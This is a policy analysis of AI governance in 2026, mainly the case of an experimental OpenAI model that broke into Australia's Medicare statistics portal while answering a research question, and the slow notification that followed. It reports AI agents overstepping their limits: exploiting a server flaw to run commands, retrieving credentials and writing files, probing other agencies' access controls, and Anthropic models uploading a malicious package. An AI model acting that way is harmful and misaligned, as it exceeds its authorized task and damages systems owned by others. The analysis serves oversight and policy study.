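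The government's secret tests were another complaint. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller developers, feared that an agency could change its testing methods after an election or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated. It cited the Anthropic dispute as evidence that this was "not just theoretical". It accepted that agencies shouldn't reveal the exact questions, since companies would train their models to pass them, but suggested that agencies describe the tests in general terms when the parties sign the contract. The final text keeps the government's right to test for "safety" and other factors it chooses.

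Other commenters had broader worries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* argued that the March draft tried to solve too many separate problems with one baseline and would drive suppliers away. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was concerned that AI could let an agency carry out a legally doubtful policy in hours, whereas courts and Congress have time to stop a policy that officials carry out by hand. Better data protection would not address that risk. Narrowing the license for any lawful purpose may help a little, but only if a supplier's terms forbid the policy and the supplier is willing to enforce them.

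*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes some industry groups had requested. CDT and its partners also got much of what they wanted, since GSA removed the ban on refusals and most of the neutrality language. It's hard to tell whose objections mattered most, because companies and civil society groups had criticized several of the same provisions. Some of the earlier commenters are relieved but still worry about how the clause will work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

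### Did comment repair the problem?

The clause meets the first two conditions for a coordination failure. Agencies, contractors and labs all have to act on it, and the March draft combined a data manager's idea of protection with a lab's guardrails and the White House's idea of neutrality. The third condition is doubtful, because no contract ran under the March wording and there is no documented case in which the "eyes off" rule let an attacker go unnoticed. The known burdens are the commenters' work and a wait of more than seven months between the first draft and the date the final text took effect.

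A shared definition of safety would not have saved most of that time, because much of the argument was about who owns improvements to a model, who pays when a contract fails, and what a reseller can promise on a lab's behalf. The dispute over the ban on refusals was about authority, like the Pentagon's dispute, and GSA ended it by dropping the demand.

The conflict between confidentiality and misuse monitoring is the closest thing here to a coordination failure. GSA may not have thought of reading prompts as safety work when it wrote the March draft. The April comments explained the problem plainly, which should have cleared up any misunderstanding, but GSA's next draft limited human review in more detail. This suggests that GSA understood the objection by June and still put confidentiality first. According to Alston & Bird, officials at a July listening session said they wanted a clause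 that protected the public's data and let agencies adopt AI quickly. Even with a definition of safety, they would still have had to choose between two real risks.

Public comment fixed the parts of the clause that depended on wording. "Government usage context" was undefined, but it became a usable test within two months of Tillipman's article, and the duties now mostly fall on companies that handle the data. For misuse monitoring, GSA still has to decide who may read a flagged conversation and on what grounds. The comment period for the formal rule would be a good time to decide. Until then, an agency and its supplier can settle the question in their own contract, preferably before an account is compromised.

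## The OpenAI breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agency had no part in OpenAI's work on the model, so it couldn't rely on a contract term like the one that requires GSA's suppliers to report violations within 72 hours. OpenAI contacted the agency almost three months later.

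Anyone can download figures on health benefits, medicines and immunizations from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the reporting tool requires no login and provides totals, not individual records.

### The break-in

OpenAI was training and evaluating the model on research questions that published statistics should answer. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI never meant to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

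Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Together with OpenAI's own account, it shows roughly what happened:

1. The model tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, and failed.
2. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian Eastern time, it turned to the Medicare portal.
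3. It found a flaw in the public reporting tool that let it run commands on the server without logging in.
4. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back, presumably to check that it could.
5. It looked through technical information and source code, still searching for the spending figure.

Most accounts date the break-in to June 18, the date in the United States, though it was already June 19 in Australia. OpenAI's warning reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when it was still September 9 in California. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the warning, but the gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

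The warning also moved slowly inside the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting, gives some of the later dates.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
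| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
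| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to parliament's committee on AI |

### What each side said the model took

OpenAI and the government agreed from the start that the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed anyone's medical records. They seemed to disagree about whether it had also changed anything.

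Albanese said on September 24 that the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's first public statement did not mention this, and Novaknown called the claim the most serious-sounding and least independently supported part of the story. But OpenAI's security team had already told Services Australia about the test file in an email on September 10, two weeks before the public statement. A few days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI publicly confirmed that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and written files.

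OpenAI also changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence of this, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. This matters more to Services Australia than the test file, because someone with a working password can return after the original vulnerability is fixed, and an agency that thinks nobody took its passwords has less reason to change them.

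OpenAI's models had also visited three other government bodies' sites in June, and those cases are less clear-cut. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public crime map supplies to every visitor's browser, and received system settings and logs. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that material was supposed to be accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents seem to have downloaded only public material, and their attempts to get past its access controls failed.

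A privacy officer would probably close the institute's case quickly. A security team would record an attempted intrusion, and an alignment researcher would find the attempt as worrying as a successful one, because the model tried to do something it wasn't permitted to do.

### A hack, a breach or misaligned activity

Albanese and much of the security press called the Medicare incident a hack, as in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). iTnews used "infiltrated", which suggests espionage, in its headline *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The privacy press preferred "breach", as in White's IAPP article *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in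 response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, which described OpenAI's promised changes as faster "data security incident reporting".

OpenAI itself described the incident in several ways. Its September email was about a "security vulnerability". A spokesperson told the BBC that the company had found the incident while reviewing "misaligned model activity". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called it "a new kind of cyber incident", in which models had used websites in ways they were "not authorised to". A week later Kwon said that the models had done things they were "not directed to" do, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Whether OpenAI directed the model matters to a developer who wants models to follow instructions, but the server's owner cares whether the access was authorized, because an intrusion does the same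 damage whether or not anyone ordered it.

All these labels are partly accurate. Non-public files left the agency, so "data breach" fits in the ordinary sense, though the GDPR's term "personal data breach" would not. "Hack" describes the method well but suggests that somebody meant to do it. Intent could matter in court, because Australia's offense of unauthorized access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense. "Misaligned" describes the cause and gives a lab reason to look at its training, but it leaves out the agency's need to fix its server.

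The label "vulnerability" probably had the clearest practical effect. Researchers who find a security flaw in a government website report it to an inbox like the one OpenAI used, usually before anyone has exploited it. Services Australia's staff therefore began by checking whether the flaw was real, and their security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI did say in its email that a model had already been inside the server, so a careful reader could have treated the report as a break-in at once. Staff would have been more likely to do so if OpenAI had mentioned the break-in in the subject line.

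### Who had to report what

Several laws require reporting of incidents like this, with different triggers and deadlines. Two of the five below were in force and applied to one of the organizations involved. The other three are useful only for comparison.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would this event qualify? | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Unauthorized access to personal information, or its disclosure or loss, that is likely to cause someone serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then notice as soon as practicable | No, on the known facts | Yes, to Services Australia as the holder of the data |
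| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after the organization in charge of the data becomes aware | No, for the same reason | No, comparison only |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or a violation of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not under the Act; arguably a cybersecurity breach under the Code | Probably not, since this was an unreleased research model |
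| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as an injury from loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No: nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reported no such deception | Yes, to OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | No | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

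On the known facts, none of these laws required OpenAI to notify Services Australia. The data protection rules require notification only when personal information is involved, and the portal provided only totals. The American laws on frontier models require reports only when there is injury or a risk of catastrophe, and looking up spending on skin medicines involves neither.

If an event like this had triggered the deadlines, two of them would have required OpenAI to report well before its email of September 10. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour limit would have ended on August 15 and California's 15-day limit on August 27. Australia's 30-day limit for assessing a suspected breach would have ended on September 11, the day after OpenAI's email.

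The rules also leave a gap in who has to report. Suppose the server had also held 10,000 patients' prescriptions and the model had copied them. The Australian scheme would then have required Services Australia to warn the patients, but the agency didn't know about the break-in. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). SB 53 still wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the copying, because the patients would have lost privacy rather than their lives. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to California's emergency office rather than to Services Australia.

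Data breach laws mostly assume that the organization that lost the data will be the first to know, but in this case OpenAI, the intruder's owner, found out first. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told the IAPP that AI companies asking for new regulation may not "know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that they had largely ignored existing cybersecurity rules. She has a point about how a lab should behave once it finds a break-in, and other duties may yet turn out to apply. But the laws in the table leave a gap in requiring prompt notice to the victim.

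### What a public monitor records

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news about AI. The monitor classifies events as incidents if an AI system has led to harm, and as hazards if one plausibly could. An AI tool writes the explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to report them as its official views.

The tool counts a break-in as harm even when nobody is injured. It calls the entry of OpenAI's models into another company's systems a "direct harm scenario" in OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). By the same reasoning, the Medicare case would be an incident, although not a "critical safety incident" in California. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), however, classifies a worldwide failure of ChatGPT as causing no harm under the framework.

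The hazard category is much looser. OECD's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* lists the Pentagon's AI strategy as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm, though no system had malfunctioned. In OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling*, the tool gave the same classification to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, on the grounds that the label implied possible vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. Judge Lin had found hardly any evidence for that. A military safety engineer would not record a policy document as a hazard, because in system safety a hazard is a specific condition that could cause a specific mishap.

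A count of "AI hazards" from the monitor therefore mixes dangerous systems with policies and legal disputes, so it would be a poor measure of how often AI nearly hurts someone. The monitor also depends on news reports, so it could not have included the Medicare break-in during the months when only OpenAI knew about it. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the case to June 18 and describes it as reported "unauthorized access", a narrower label that is more useful to a security team. But the page also relies on reports that began in September.

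### Anthropic's break-ins and OpenAI's wiki

Anthropic had similar incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published that September, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behavior.

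The Anthropic models had permission to attack only simulated targets, while OpenAI's model had a harmless research question and no permission to attack anything. An alignment researcher would study these as different failures, because the Anthropic models were mistaken about their setting and OpenAI's model overstepped its task. The failures look much the same to the owners of the computers. Isolating the test network would have prevented both kinds of break-in, whatever the models believed.

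At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This is a competitor's promise about a hypothetical case, so it proves little about how quickly Anthropic would act, but it does show that a lab can use the word "misalignment" and still recognize a duty to warn people quickly.

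OpenAI's handling of a different incident suggests that labs and victims can mean different things by an incident worth disclosing. From mid-May, its agents made thousands of edits to a dormant German wiki for software developers. After independent researchers published the story in early September, OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the incident publicly because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That reason makes sense if disclosure is meant to teach researchers about model behavior, since another example of a known problem may add little. But it doesn't justify the silence to the wiki's owner, who was not affected by the earlier incidents. Engadget also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had kept quiet while under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests a less flattering explanation.

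According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after the researchers' report came out. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia, along with reports on six cases of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) called the same cases "safety incidents". Such reports can help other labs recognize a problem, but the owner of a breached server needs more basic information much sooner, such as when the model got in, how it did so, and what it took.

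### Where the time went

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after that.

Late detection therefore accounts for more than half of the delay. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident led it to look back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia didn't notice it either. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced labs can't see its own agent probing another organization's system in real time, companies that use agents should assume they can't either. A shared definition of "AI safety" would have done little to speed up detection. OpenAI may have watched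 training runs less closely because looking up health statistics didn't seem dangerous, but no published evidence shows this.

OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it contacted anyone, and that it had learned to share even partial information. It had a lot to examine. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations about incidents of this kind, and says its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs over $500,000 a day. Some early findings were surely ambiguous, as the Victorian access key still is.

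But the wait didn't produce a complete account, since the email was still wrong about credentials. OpenAI could have sent five paragraphs with the same caveats in August. It also told the agencies at different times, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Victorian health department heard on September 10, the crime statistics bureau on September 18, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, the day Albanese went public. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, said Altman had not mentioned the incident. That would be damning if Altman knew about it then, but there is no public evidence that he did.

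OpenAI seems to have given its own investigation priority over the agency's chance to protect itself. It does not seem to have meant to hide the break-in for good, since it sent the email without any clear legal duty to do so, and the agency might never have found out otherwise.

Different meanings of "AI safety" mattered most in how OpenAI sent the warning. Kwon said the company had used a public inbox because "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The Signals Directorate took five days to hear, and the prime minister's office took nine. A direct call to the directorate would probably have saved most of the first delay and some of the second. If OpenAI's staff had thought of the incident as a break-in from the beginning, they might also have followed the habits of security teams and called in August, but Kwon's own explanation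 for the wait concerned facts rather than definitions.

The known harm is modest. In *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), Information Age reported that Albanese considered the direct effects minor. But for at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of the flaw, the server would still carry out instructions from anyone who found it. No evidence has emerged that anyone else used it. The case meets the first three conditions for a coordination failure, if only because the risk lasted longer than it had to. A shared meaning of "AI safety" would probably have removed a few days of that risk, while better monitoring and an earlier email would have removed most of it.

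### A duty to tell the victim

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had sent its warning in an unacceptable way (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His government set up a taskforce, began a rapid review and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome.

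OpenAI says it will now notify affected organizations immediately and send regular updates. It has added network restrictions and monitoring, and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. It also promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, who are due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. In the United States, the Hugging Face break-in prompted a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models. That power wouldn't have helped Services Australia, because nobody would have known to use it while the break-in went unnoticed.

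A reporting law could close the gap without settling whether these events are breaches, hacks or misalignment. If a developer learns that its model has entered someone else's computer without permission, the law could require it to tell the owner and the national cybersecurity agency within, say, 72 hours, and to correct any errors in the report later. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by about August 15.

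Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as entry without permission. Agents visit a huge number of web pages, and the crime map gave its credentials to every visitor, so a broad rule could produce more reports of ordinary browsing than agencies could handle. A rule limited to successful break-ins would be easier to follow, but it would exclude the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which came before the same model got into the Medicare portal.
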